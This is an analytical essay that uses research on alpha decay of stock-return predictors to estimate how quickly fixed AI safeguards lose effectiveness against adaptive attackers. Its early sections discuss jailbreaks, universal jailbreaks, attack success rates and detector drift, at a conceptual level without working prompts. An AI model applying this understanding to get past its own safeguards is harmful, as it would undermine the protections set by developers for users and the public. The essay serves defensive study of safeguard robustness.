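# Alpha decay in trading as evidence about how fast adaptive attackers erode AI defenses

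## Alpha decay and the decay of a fixed safeguard

Alpha is the return an investment strategy earns above what its exposure to known risks would earn. If a fund gains 9% in a year when funds carrying the same risks gain 7%, its alpha is 2%. Alpha decay is the fall in that extra return over time, and it happens largely because other investors learn of the strategy and start to trade on it. Researchers have measured this decay across hundreds of strategies, some over decades.

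AI developers face a similar-looking problem. They release products with safeguards, such as filters that block spam, classifiers that flag payments on stolen cards, and training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a crime. People who want to get around a safeguard study it and change their methods, so a safeguard that nobody updates tends to block less over time. The speed of this decline is hard to estimate because there is little data. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), models change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes progress in resisting attacks, though attackers still succeed at a high rate.

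This section compares AI with finance because finance has the long records that AI lacks. No known study uses alpha decay to estimate how long an AI safeguard lasts, so the comparison below is new and its numbers are rough.

### How a trading edge fades

Suppose an investor finds a signal in company accounts that identifies stocks trading at $99 that will trade at $100 a month later, while other stocks of equal risk stay flat. The signal earns about 1% a month. The gap between a stock's price and what it is worth is called a mispricing. Then other investors find the same signal. Their orders push the price up to $99.50, and anyone who buys at that price earns only about 0.5%. More buying takes the price to $99.70. If trading costs 30 cents a share, nobody profits by paying more than $99.70, so the buying stops. The signal still predicts a return of about 0.3% a month, but trading costs cancel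 the profit.

Arbitrage is trading against a mispricing. In the textbook version, a trader buys a security in one market and sells the same security at a higher price in another, with no capital and no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why real arbitrage rarely works this way. They imagine two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one trading at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the cheap one and sells the expensive one must deposit DM6,500. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader makes DM2,500 on each contract. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange demands another DM5,000, and a trader who can't raise it has to close the position at a loss, even if the prices would eventually have converged. Professionals mostly do arbitrage with other people's money, and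 clients who see only the loss may withdraw that money just when the gap is widest.

Arbitrage cost covers fees, the risk of such losses, and price impact, which is the tendency of a trader's own orders to move the price. Because of this cost, a decline usually levels off above zero, at a level called the floor.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors, which are measurable traits of stocks, such as company size or past return, that have forecast their returns. If a predictor's return is payment for bearing risk, publication should not change it, because investors who hear of it have no reason to take on more of the risk. If the return was a fluke of the data in which researchers found it (the in-sample data), it should vanish in any other (out-of-sample) data, whether or not anyone reads the paper. This problem is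 called overfitting. Only when the return comes from mispricing does other people's learning cause it to decline, which is called the publication effect. The average return fell by more than half after publication, but not all of that fall came from new traders, so the publication effect has to be separated from overfitting.

*When Anomalies Are Publicized Broadly, Do Institutions Trade Accordingly?* (Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu, 2019) examines large investors' holdings from 1982 to 2013 and 14 anomalies, which are return patterns that standard models of risk do not explain. Institutions as a group did not exploit the anomalies over the whole period. They began to do so around the time each anomaly was published and kept moving in that direction for several years, led by hedge funds and other fast-trading institutions. Heavier institutional trading preceded lower returns among published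 anomalies, but the researchers found no significant link among those not yet published. This evidence about timing matches what the $99 example predicts, though it does not prove that the trading caused the decline.

### Two meanings of the term

Researchers also use "alpha decay" to mean the decline, after a stock is bought, in the return it earns beyond what its risks would explain. Decay rates for the two senses are easy to confuse. *Alpha Decay* (Di Mascio, Lines and Naik, 2017) measured this decline using 1.15 million orders from 692 professionally managed portfolios between 2001 and 2013. The extra return averaged 36 basis points (0.36%) in the first month. It shrank steadily and reached zero after about a year, with a half-life of roughly four months.

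In that study, a single piece of private information loses its value over time. A manager decides that a company is worth more than its price and buys the stock, and over the following months public news tends to prove the manager right. Managers deliberately slow this process by buying in small pieces, so as not to reveal what they know. They reach a third of the full position after one month and 90% after eight, and they trade faster when more rivals are likely to hold the same view. After a year the information is worthless, but the manager's way of finding such stocks may be as good as ever, and the decay starts over with the next idea.

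Pénasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, uses the term to mean that a whole strategy's abnormal return falls as market participants learn about it. Fresh trades using the same strategy do not restore that return. Past returns can hide the decay for a while. In the example above, an investor who already held the stock at $99 gained 50 cents at once when the newcomers arrived, so the strategy seemed to do best just as its future return was shrinking. For the most commonly studied anomalies, Pénasse finds that measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4% a year.

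A spam filter's owner applies it to every message, so the closest equivalent in finance is a whole trading strategy, not a single trade. The four-month half-life applies to single trades, so it doesn't indicate how long a filter will last. From here on, alpha decay means the fading of a strategy.

### Fixed safeguards and adaptive attackers

A fixed safeguard is a filter, classifier or trained refusal that its developer does not update after release. For example, an email provider might collect thousands of messages, pay people to mark each one as spam or genuine, and train a classifier on the results. The classifier scores each new message on features common in spam, and the provider blocks any message that scores above a threshold. It might block 98% of spam in its first week, after which the provider leaves it unchanged. Spammers can open accounts with the same provider, watch which of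 their messages arrive and send more like those. Over time, the spam reaching the filter looks less and less like the spam in its training data.

Spammers who work this way are adaptive attackers, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines as attackers who "explicitly modify their attack strategy to counter a defense's design" and spend considerable resources doing so. The paper criticizes the usual practice of testing chatbot defenses on static sets of attacks that worked against an earlier model. A defense can block every attack in such a set and still fail against someone who studies the defense itself. This is similar to overfitting in finance, where a trading rule performs well on the data used to find it but may fail on new data.

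A bypass is a method that gets prohibited content or conduct past a safeguard. For chatbots, it is usually called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is a single bypass that works across many harmful requests to a model. Researchers score attacks by attack success rate, which may mean the share of attempts that get through or the share of test tasks on which the attacker eventually gets through. An attacker who fails 99 times on every task and succeeds on the hundredth try scores 1% by attempts and 100% by tasks.

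A fixed safeguard can also become less effective when nobody is trying to evade it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study assumes that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not tailor anything to it. The jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as users finding new ways around the chatbots' own refusals. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels, with no new human labeling, prevented most of the loss. The unchanged detector would presumably have done worse against people deliberately trying to evade it.

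### Two ways to map one field onto the other

The comparison can run in two directions, depending on whose edge is fading.

In this analogy, the safeguard is like a trading strategy, and the share of abuse it blocks is like the strategy's edge. Attackers reduce that share just as rival traders reduce a strategy's edge. The equivalent of publishing the strategy is attackers finding out how the safeguard works.

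In the bypass mapping, the bypass is the trading strategy and its attack success rate is the strategy's edge. Defenders reduce that rate by patching. Publication corresponds to defenders learning about the bypass, though other attackers may learn about it at the same time and start using it.

Suppose a spammer finds a new format that gets through a filter. Under the safeguard mapping, the filter has lost some of its edge, while under the bypass mapping, the format is a new strategy that will earn money until the provider retrains the filter. If the provider never retrains it, defenders do nothing to erode the bypass, so the bypass mapping has no decay to measure. The safeguard mapping is therefore the one that applies to how long a *fixed* safeguard lasts, because the bypass mapping needs a defender who responds.

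Neither mapping fits perfectly. Rival traders erode an edge as a side effect of seeking profit, because their buying moves the price, whereas attackers want the filter to fail and defenders want to remove the bypass, which they have no use for themselves. The bypass mapping does have a fairly natural counterpart to crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions, so returns shrink and they all try to close them at the same time. When thousands of people use the same jailbreak, the developer is more likely to notice it, and a single patch then stops it working for all of them.

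Most of the evidence on safeguards fits the safeguard mapping, including the evidence on spam filters, malware classifiers, payment-card fraud detection, published jailbreak defenses, and the protections on deployed frontier models. The bypass mapping fits Tensor Trust, an online game in which players copied one another's attacks and repaired their own defenses. It also applies when a frontier model developer patches a reported jailbreak.

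### What it means for a safeguard to last

When people say that a safeguard lasted six months, they may have any of several quantities in mind.

Average performance lost is the drop in the share of all abuse attempts that the safeguard blocks. The unchanged detector that Piet and colleagues tested lost 5.3 percentage points in nine months.

Time to the first bypass is how long it takes anyone to get through once. It depends at least as much on how many people are trying, and how skilled they are, as on the safeguard's average performance. In its best month, the same detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, since 1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63. The operator of a spam filter can ignore one success in 500, but if a safeguard protects instructions for making a weapon, one success may cause all the harm it was meant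 to prevent, particularly if the success is a universal jailbreak that the finder can share.

The floor is the level at which the decline stops. A spam filter that nobody updates may keep catching careless spammers for years because they never adapt. The floor doesn't show how fast a defense declines, and some of the best-known attack studies are about the floor. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and state that they did not set out to study how hard any particular defense is to break. Their results are therefore evidence of how far a defense can fall, and much weaker evidence of how many weeks the fall would take.

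Finance researchers have measured the loss in average performance many times, and the floor less precisely. Finance has no good counterpart to the first bypass. A single rival who discovers a trading strategy reduces its profit for the original trader only slightly, whereas a single attacker with a universal jailbreak may defeat the purpose of the safeguard. This limits how the finance numbers can be used, even if the rest of the comparison holds.

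### A curve for the decline

A simple formula ties the starting level, the floor and the speed together:

E(t) = F + (E0 − F) exp(−kt)

Here E(t) is the safeguard's performance at time t after release, E0 is its performance at release, F is the floor and k sets the speed of decay. The formula follows from assuming that performance falls at a rate proportional to its distance above the floor, or dE/dt = −k(E − F). The half-life, the time it takes for that distance to halve, is ln2/k, or about 0.693/k.

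Suppose the spam filter blocks 98% of spam at release, with a floor of 60% and a half-life of six months, so that k is about 0.116 a month. It can lose at most 38 points. After six months it has lost 19 of them and blocks 79%. After a year it blocks 69.5%, and after two years about 62%. It never falls to 49%, half its original performance, because the floor is higher than that.

The example also shows that two measurements can't determine both the floor and the half-life. Someone who knew only that the filter blocked 98% at release and 79% six months later could fit a floor of 60% and a half-life of six months. A floor of zero and a half-life of about 19 months would fit just as well. The first fit predicts 62% at month 24 and the second predicts 41%, so it takes a long record to tell them apart.

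The shape of the decay curve is an assumption. McLean and Pontiff write that they know of no theory about how long a published predictor should take to decay or what mathematical form the decay should have. The shape is open to argument even for single trades, where the data are much richer. Di Mascio, Lines and Naik (2015), in an earlier draft of *Alpha Decay*, fitted both a power function, which falls quickly at first and then slowly, and an exponential function. The power function accounted for 88% of the variation and the exponential for 80%.

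A good fit would not show what caused a decline either. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, points out that changes in the reward for bearing risk, volatility, trading costs or the makeup of the sample can all produce the same pattern as crowding, and so can chance. In Lee's stylized trading game, the remaining edge is a/(N + 1), where a is a constant and N is the number of traders. Such an edge shrinks as traders join, and it depends on time only because joining takes time. Lee also proves that changing opportunities can produce the same decline while the number of traders stays constant.

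A safeguard's performance may also decline suddenly rather than gradually. If someone posts a universal jailbreak, performance against the people who read the post may collapse within a day, and a half-life would not describe that decline. Averaging can make such a drop look smooth. In an extreme example from finance, Lee notes that successive 36-month averages of purely random returns have a correlation of 0.97 because each shares 35 months with the next. Piet and colleagues averaged their detector's misses over 28-day windows. This averaging cannot explain a nine-month rise in misses, but it would make a sudden jump during those months appear on their chart as a four-week slope.

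## Ninety-seven stock-return predictors after publication

A spam filter may do worse in use than in testing because spammers adapted to it or because the tests overstated how good it was. A trading strategy can disappoint for similar reasons. McLean and Pontiff estimated how much each reason contributes by tracking 97 stock-return predictors from the data originally used to identify them through 2013.

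### Three periods for each predictor

McLean and Pontiff searched finance, accounting and economics journals for studies in which a publicly available trait of a company predicted which stocks would do better than others, at the 5% significance level. They found 80 such studies, some with more than one predictor. The traits include a company's size, its stock's recent return, its ratio of sales to share price, and downgrades of its credit rating. The replication is not exact. For example, the original downgrade study used Moody's ratings, which the standard database lacks, so they used Standard & Poor's ratings.

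For most predictors, they ranked stocks by the trait, bought the fifth that should do best according to the original study, and sold short the fifth that should do worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, which earns money if the price falls. If the first group gains 1.4% in a month and the second gains 0.8%, this long-short portfolio earns 0.6%, or 60 basis points. A rise or fall in the whole market affects both groups and mostly cancels out. The figures below are these long-short returns, without further adjustment for risk.

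The data for each predictor covered three periods. On average, the original study's sample lasted 323 months, the gap between the end of that sample and journal publication lasted 56 months, and the period after publication lasted 156 months.

The middle period separates the two explanations. Its months fall outside the original data, so a pattern that was only a fluke of that data should not be expected to continue. But most investors have not yet read the paper, so they have little reason to trade on it. A fall in returns during this period therefore mainly indicates overfitting, while a further fall after publication suggests that investors learned from the paper.

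McLean and Pontiff estimate both falls with one regression:

R_it = α_i + β1 S_it + β2 P_it + e_it

Here R_it is the return of predictor i in month t, α_i is that predictor's average return in the original sample, and e_it is noise. The dummy variable S is 1 between the end of the sample and publication, and 0 otherwise. The dummy variable P is 1 after publication, and 0 before. Since S goes back to 0 when P becomes 1, β2 measures the whole loss since the original sample, and the difference between β2 and β1 is the extra loss after publication.

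The average return in the original samples was 58.2 basis points a month. If overfitting explained all of it, both coefficients would be −58.2. If it all came from mispricing that traders removed upon publication, β1 would be zero and β2 would be −58.2. If the predictors were sound and nobody responded to the papers, both would be zero.

### The average decline

The estimates fall between these extremes.

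| Period | Return a month | Loss since the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 58.2 basis points | none |
| After the sample, before publication | 43.2 basis points | 15.0 basis points (26%) |
| After publication | 24.5 basis points | 33.7 basis points (58%) |

Returns fell from 58.2 basis points to 43.2 before publication and to 24.5 after it, which are declines of 26% and 58% from the starting level. The publication effect is the difference between the two declines, or 32 percentage points.

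The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some investors hear of a finding before a journal publishes it. Papers appeared on SSRN, an online library of working papers, about a year before publication on average. If early readers caused part of the first 15.0 basis points of decline, overfitting explains less than 26% and the publication effect is larger than 32 percentage points.

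The 32 points also understate the effect because they are a share of 58.2 basis points, and some of that return may never have existed outside the original data. If the predictors were really earning 43.2 basis points when the papers came out, the loss of 18.7 basis points was 43% of their return.

The standard error on the total loss is 9.0 basis points, which gives a wide 95% range of roughly 16 to 51 basis points, or 28% to 88% of the original return. McLean and Pontiff can reject both the hypothesis that returns stayed the same and the hypothesis that they vanished.

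Trading became cheaper over these decades, and that alone could have reduced the returns of every predictor. McLean and Pontiff therefore add time fixed effects, which compare each predictor's return with the average for all predictors in the same month, so anything that affects them all equally drops out. Returns after publication are still 31.0 basis points lower, a decline of 53%. But the loss before publication grows to 17.9 basis points, which leaves 13.1 for the publication effect instead of 18.7. The total decline is thus better established than its division between overfitting and learning. That division is also in dispute, because Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) found that predictors mined mechanically from 29,000 accounting ratios keep about half their predictive power after the sample period, much like published ones.

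### The path from year to year

McLean and Pontiff also split the later periods into shorter ones. In the first 12 months after the original sample, returns were about the same as before. They were more than 20 basis points lower for the rest of the period before publication, and stayed near that level for the first two years after it. They were 40.8 basis points below the original level in the third year and 43.3 in the fourth. The gap narrowed to 20.5 in the fifth year and averaged 33.9 after that.

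McLean and Pontiff urge caution with this path because each short period contains few months of data, which reduces statistical power. The partial recovery in the fifth year may well be noise.

The flat first year is odd if overfitting caused most of the early loss, because a fluke should disappear as soon as the new data begin. Some investors may already have been buying, pushing up prices and hiding the decay for a while, as *Understanding Alpha Decay* describes. McLean and Pontiff looked for a related effect in an earlier version of their paper, reasoning that new money would prop up returns for longer in portfolios whose stocks change slowly. Those portfolios did decay less after publication, but the difference was not statistically significant. The flat year may have a real cause or may be chance.

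The delay after publication is easier to explain. A journal's cover date is only a rough guide to when investors learn of a predictor, and some will read the paper years later. Managers also need time to test a strategy and raise money for it. Calluzzo and colleagues also observed that the shift in institutional trading continued for several years.

An exponential curve fits this path poorly because such a curve falls fastest at the start, whereas these returns held steady for a year, dropped, held steady again and then dropped further. The data are noisy, though, so several other shapes would probably fit about equally well.

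### Signs that traders responded

If investors learned from the papers, their trading should have changed along with the returns. McLean and Pontiff therefore ran the same regression on several measures of trading in the stocks each predictor selects.

After adjusting for the general growth of trading over time, the number of shares traded was about 19% higher after publication than in the original sample, and the dollar value of trading was about 10% higher. Both measures had already risen before publication, by about 9% and 7% respectively, which supports the suspicion that some investors knew about the predictors early.

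Short selling gives a more specific test, because an investor who follows a predictor sells short only the stocks predicted to do badly. In the original samples, the share of a company's stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among those stocks than among the stocks predicted to do well. The gap grew to 0.31 points before publication and 0.46 after it, about three times its original size. A general increase in trading would not explain this, since it would not favor one side of the portfolio. Some short sellers were evidently betting against these stocks before any paper appeared, though they may have chosen them by studying companies one at a time.

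The returns of published predictors also began to move together. Before publication, a predictor's portfolio gained about 0.75% when the average portfolio of other unpublished predictors gained 1%, and it showed almost no relation to portfolios based on published ones. After publication, the link to unpublished predictors nearly disappeared, and the portfolio gained about 0.64% for each 1% gain in the published group. McLean and Pontiff think the same investors now trade all the published strategies, so money moves in and out of those strategies at the same time.

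The trading evidence makes it much more plausible that investors copying published predictors caused returns to decline than the returns data alone would. Investors would have no reason to trade on a pure fluke, and it's hard to see why a fluke's returns would start to move with those of other published predictors at publication. Still, the evidence doesn't prove that the trading caused the whole decline.

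### Which predictors lost the most

Predictors with high returns in the original sample lost more. McLean and Pontiff say this is consistent with traders pursuing the most profitable strategies, but their coefficients allow another explanation. Their estimates imply that a predictor that originally earned 100 basis points a month loses about 38 basis points before publication and about another 17 after it. A predictor that originally earned 30 loses almost nothing before publication and about 16 after it.

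The more profitable predictor loses more, but nearly all the difference arises before publication. Overfitting would produce that pattern, because the highest returns in any sample tend to be the most inflated by luck. Early traders could also produce it, as McLean and Pontiff note. The coefficients don't show a larger publication effect for predictors that looked more profitable.

In an earlier version of the paper, the number of academic citations a study received explained little of the decay beyond what the publication date already explained. Predictors based only on prices and trading data had the largest estimated decline, but it did not differ significantly from that of the others.

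The returns that remained are more clearly related to the cost of trading. McLean and Pontiff measured five traits that affect this cost: company size, the value of trading in the stock, the bid-ask spread, whether the company pays dividends, and idiosyncratic risk. The bid-ask spread is the gap between a stock's buying and selling prices at the same moment. Idiosyncratic risk comes from price movements that don't follow the market or the stock's industry, so a trader can't cancel it by taking an opposite position in similar stocks.

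Large, heavily traded stocks with low idiosyncratic risk are cheaper to trade against, and predictors concentrated in such stocks had lower returns after publication. To compare portfolios, McLean and Pontiff ranked all stocks from 0 to 1 on each trait. A portfolio whose stocks ranked 0.1 higher in idiosyncratic risk earned about 20 basis points a month more after publication, which is a big difference given that the average predictor earned 24.5.

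But the same portfolio had earned about 21 basis points more before publication. Idiosyncratic risk therefore predicted returns in both periods but hardly affected how far they fell. The same was broadly true of the other costs, except for the dollar value of trading. A portfolio that ranked 0.1 higher on that measure lost about 11 basis points more after publication. McLean and Pontiff give the most likely explanation for the general pattern, which is that some skilled traders were using these strategies before the papers came out and had already reduced the returns that were cheap to exploit.

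### Why some of the return survives

An average of 13 years after publication, the typical predictor still earned more than two-fifths of its original return. Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out of Sample Alphas*, treat this persistence as a challenge to market efficiency, since investors who learn of an alpha should eliminate it. Part of the remaining return may compensate investors for risk, which publication would not remove. Much of the rest may cost too much to collect.

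*Costly arbitrage and the myth of idiosyncratic risk* (Pontiff, 2006) divides the costs of arbitrage into transaction costs, which a trader pays when entering and leaving a position, and holding costs, which the trader bears for as long as the position stays open. Idiosyncratic risk is a holding cost, and Pontiff concludes from earlier research that it is the largest cost arbitrageurs face. A trader who is right about a stock may still wait months for the price to correct, and a surprise about the company in that time can wipe out the profit.

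Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated transaction costs for 204 anomalies. They chose trading methods that kept costs down, then subtracted half the bid-ask spread for each purchase or sale. The average anomaly earned 68 basis points a month before costs in its original sample and 44 after costs. After publication, it earned 9 basis points a month after costs, or 4 when they also restricted the data to the years after 2005. These figures exclude price impact and the fees for borrowing shares to sell short. Those fees alone average roughly 10 to 20 basis points a month, enough to eliminate the remaining profit.

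So a predictor can keep a good part of its return before costs while an investor who trades on it earns almost nothing after them. Similarly, the stock at $99.70 was still mispriced by 30 cents, but collecting those 30 cents would have cost 30 cents.

If trading costs limit how far returns fall, the remaining returns should be concentrated in stocks that are expensive to trade. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, found this pattern in about 200 published anomalies. Across all stocks, the anomalies' median return fell from 48 basis points a month through 2005 to 19 afterward. Among roughly the 3,000 largest stocks, which make up 90% of the market's value, it fell from 26 to 7. Because the comparison is by date, it can't separate the effect of publication from that of faster and cheaper trading. It does show that the remaining return comes mostly from very small companies, where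 spreads are wider and fewer institutions invest.

A comparison between countries also fits this account. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep traders from correcting prices elsewhere.

Mispricing also persists because some investors keep creating it. Calluzzo and colleagues found that institutions that were neither hedge funds nor frequent traders traded against the anomalies even after publication, buying stocks that, according to the research, investors should avoid. Traders who exploit a predictor therefore have to keep correcting the prices that other investors distort.

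There is a more basic reason to expect a floor, and it would apply even if trading were free. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, start from the fact that finding out what a stock is worth costs money. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, an analyst who paid for information would do no better than an investor who paid for none, so analysts would stop paying. But prices would then no longer contain their information, and one analyst who resumed work could make a large profit. The market therefore settles at what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium," in which prices are wrong by just enough for analysts to recover the cost of their research.

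Their model makes this precise. The payoff of a risky asset has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost c and another that nobody can learn in advance. Random changes in the asset's supply stop other investors from reading the information directly off the price. Traders keep choosing to pay until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. When some traders pay and others don't, the result is

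1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1)/n

The left side is the share of the learnable information that is missing from the price. On the right, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, about 10.5% of the learnable information is missing from the price. If the cost c doubles, about 22% is missing. Lowering the cost reduces this share, but only until every trader pays for the information. Below that cost, the formula no longer applies, and the price still does not reveal everything.

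The amount of random noise in supply does not appear in the formula. More noise makes the price less informative at first, which makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it until the price is as informative as before.

In these terms, publishing a predictor sharply cuts the cost of information, because an investor who once needed years of research can now read a paper. Under the model, the mispricing should then shrink but not disappear completely, since investors still have to obtain the data, check that the pattern holds, keep watching it and pay trading costs.

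### Predictions for a fixed safeguard

If a safeguard lost performance in the same proportions as a published predictor loses return, a filter that blocked 98% of spam in its developers' tests would block about 73% of new spam from senders who had not adapted to it. Once senders learned to evade it, its block rate would settle at about 41%. Nothing so far justifies applying the finance percentages directly to safeguards, but the three stages can be tested.

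The first loss, from overfitting, should appear before attackers adapt. To measure it, a developer needs abuse collected after the training data ended, from people who have not yet studied the safeguard. Without that measurement, a developer who compares test results with performance a year later will blame attackers for some of the loss that overfitting caused.

Attackers' learning should cause a further loss, probably after a delay and with no clear starting point. A few skilled people will find weaknesses before anyone describes them publicly, and others will take time to copy them. In finance, the largest losses came in the third and fourth years after publication. Part of that delay was the time investors took to read journals and move money, so it isn't evidence that spammers would also need three years.

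A defense's effectiveness should stop declining before it reaches zero if attacks cost something and attackers want to profit. Suppose a spammer can earn $50 from a campaign that gets past the filter, but finding a way past it costs $80. The spammer will leave the filter alone. If new software cuts the cost to $40, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the filter hasn't changed. The level at which effectiveness settles should therefore be lower when attacks are cheaper or success is worth more. An attacker who wants to cause harm and doesn't care about profit could push it lower still.

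How hard a safeguard is to attack should also be a better predictor of its performance than of the damage from publicity. If skilled attackers have already exploited the easy weaknesses, a safeguard that is easy to attack will be performing badly before anyone publishes a bypass, and publication may not make it much worse.

A forecast for a single safeguard should be far less certain than a forecast for the average across safeguards. The 97 predictors' average returns after publication had a standard deviation of 51.6 basis points, about twice their mean. If those returns followed a bell curve, about three in ten predictors would have lost money, though some of that spread is luck. McLean and Pontiff cite earlier research in which returns to momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, rose after the strategy was published in 1993, while index funds based on company size and value stopped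 earning alpha.

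## Trading strategies that weakened without being published

McLean and Pontiff's predictors lost more than half their return after publication, but trading also became faster and much cheaper in those decades. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers need a control group of strategies that looked just as good in the same data but never appeared in a journal. If publication caused the decline, the control group's returns should have fallen less.

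Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, used a computer to build a group of unpublished predictors. The returns of this group fell about as much as those of the published predictors.

### Mining 29,000 accounting ratios

Chen and colleagues started with 241 items from companies' annual accounts, such as sales, inventories and debt, and added each company's market value. They divided every item, and its change over the year, by each of 65 denominators. Removing duplicates left 29,315 ratios. No theory guided the choice, and some are odd, such as income taxes paid divided by the value of property and equipment. Every June, they ranked stocks by each ratio, bought the 10% at one end of the ranking and sold short the 10% at the other.

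They then matched these ratios to about 200 published predictors. If the original study of a predictor used data from 1963 to 1990, for example, they tested all the ratios on those same years and weighted large and small companies as the study did. They kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2, meaning its average return was more than two standard errors from zero. About 6,000 ratios passed for each predictor. They rescaled every strategy so that it earned 100 basis points a month in the original sample.

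After the original samples ended, the published predictors earned 53 basis points a month on this scale and the mined ratios earned 51. In both groups, the average return over the previous five years rose as the original sample neared its end, fell for the next five years and then leveled off for another five. But a five-year average would make even a sudden drop look like a five-year decline, so the similar timing is weak evidence about exactly how fast returns fell.

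To check whether the published predictors simply had weaker statistical support to begin with, Chen and colleagues kept only ratios whose t-statistic was within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average return was within 30%. The results barely changed. For example, 171 ratios closely matched book-to-market, which compares a company's accounting value with its market value. Book-to-market earned 96 basis points a month from 1963 to 1990 and 62 from 1991 to 2021, while the matched ratios went from 83 to 69. For momentum, the matched ratios fell proportionally more than the published predictor. Momentum fell from 138 to 66, and its 44 matched ratios fell from 129 to 48.

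Many of the mined accounting ratios must have captured something real about prices. To see how flukes behave, the researchers ran the same search on 3,160 portfolios built from the letters in stock tickers, for instance by buying companies whose ticker starts with A and selling short those whose ticker starts with B. The best of these portfolios earned roughly nothing afterward, while the accounting ratios kept half their return.

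### The weakening after 2004

The mined strategies lost most of their strength after 2004. Each June, Chen and colleagues sorted all the strategies by their average return over the previous 30 years and recorded each strategy's return over the following year. The table covers the 20% of strategies with the most negative past returns. An investor would reverse these strategies, so the table shows negative returns as gains.

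| Mined strategies | Past 30 years, a month | Next year, a month | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each stock, all years | 59.3 basis points | 49.4 basis points | 17% |
| Equal weight on each stock, 2004–2020 | 59.9 basis points | 27.1 basis points | 55% |
| Weighted by company size, all years | 37.6 basis points | 16.3 basis points | 57% |
| Weighted by company size, 2004–2020 | 37.2 basis points | 4.6 basis points | 88% |

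Overfitting can't easily explain the difference between the periods. The researchers used the same selection rule every year, and the selected strategies had similar past returns and t-statistics in both periods, so luck should have inflated those figures by a similar amount.

An even clearer case is the 20 accounting items that gave the strongest results in data from 1963 to 1980. They include growth in assets, new borrowing, new share issues and rising inventories. Strategies based on these items earned about as much from 1981 to 2004 as they had before 1981, but only about 40% as much after 2004. A result that holds up in 24 years of new data is very unlikely to be a fluke, so something in the market must have changed.

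Publication and cheaper trading are both possible causes of the decline. Journals published the main papers on asset growth in 2004 and 2008. US markets began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001, and algorithmic trading spread soon afterward. Chen and Welch name both causes for the low returns since 2005 and write that returns shrank whether or not an anomaly had already been published by then.

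Chen and colleagues also included the 2004 break in a regression of published predictors' returns. Without it, predictors that journals did not attribute to risk lost 42 of their 100 basis points of return after the original sample ended. When the regression included an indicator for the years after 2004, that loss vanished and the indicator showed a loss of 60 basis points. This is only weak evidence that the date explains the whole decline. The median predictor in the dataset was published in 2006, so most of the months after publication also fall after 2004, which leaves the regression little data to separate the two effects. The 95% range allows a loss of up to 28 basis points from the end of the sample.

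McLean and Pontiff's comparison of predictors within the same month controls for time more finely and still leaves a publication effect of about 23% of the original return. But that comparison includes only predictors that researchers published at some point.

The size of the publication effect depends on how researchers measure it. In another of Chen and colleagues' regressions, which does not control for the calendar, predictors not attributed to risk lost 25% of their return when the sample ended and another 21% at publication. Without the rescaling to 100 basis points, the extra loss at publication was about 9% of the original return. Neither estimate of the publication loss differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

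### Could trading on published predictors have hurt the mined ones?

A good objection to the mining result is that mined and published strategies often pick the same stocks. Suppose hedge funds read a paper on asset growth and start to buy companies whose assets grow slowly. Their orders raise those companies' share prices. A mined ratio that compares the change in assets with operating expenses would select many of the same companies, so its return would fall too, even though nobody had heard of it. In that case the mined ratios are a poor control group, because publication also affected them.

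Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out. They dropped mined strategies whose correlation with the matched published predictor was above 0.10 in the original sample, and the later returns hardly changed. They also looked separately at strategies that did not resemble any predictor known from research at the time. Those with stronger t-statistics than the published predictor later performed about as well as it did, and those with weaker t-statistics did somewhat worse.

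These checks weaken the reply but don't rule it out. They cover only research whose data ended by the same date as the matched predictor's, and a ratio unlike anything in print in 1980 may closely resemble one in a 2004 paper. This is quite likely, because Chen and colleagues found that data mining turns up the themes of later research decades in advance. The checks also use correlations from before publication. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors began to move with other published ones only after publication, so two strategies could look unrelated in the original sample and still lose returns to the same traders later.

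The match between 53% and 51% could also be a coincidence. If peer review selects sturdier predictors, the published ones might have kept 73% of their return without publicity, then lost 20 percentage points because of it. The close matching on past returns makes this less plausible, but academics may know things about a predictor that its past returns don't show.

Data on who trades what would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could look at stocks that a mined ratio selects but no published predictor does. If short selling in those stocks grew after 2004, traders were probably finding the patterns themselves or taking advantage of lower costs. If the mined ratio instead began to move with a published predictor soon after that predictor appeared in print, the decay probably spread from publication. Journal delays might also help. When two similar papers are finished in the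 same year and one is published three years after the other, the difference between their strategies' returns during those three years comes closer to measuring the effect of publication alone.

Such tests need a lot of data because monthly returns are noisy. In a newer version of their paper, Chen and colleagues write that this noise makes it hard to date the decay, and so to separate the effects of publication from those of changes in technology (conclusion reproduced on the Japanese economics blog himaginary, 2026).

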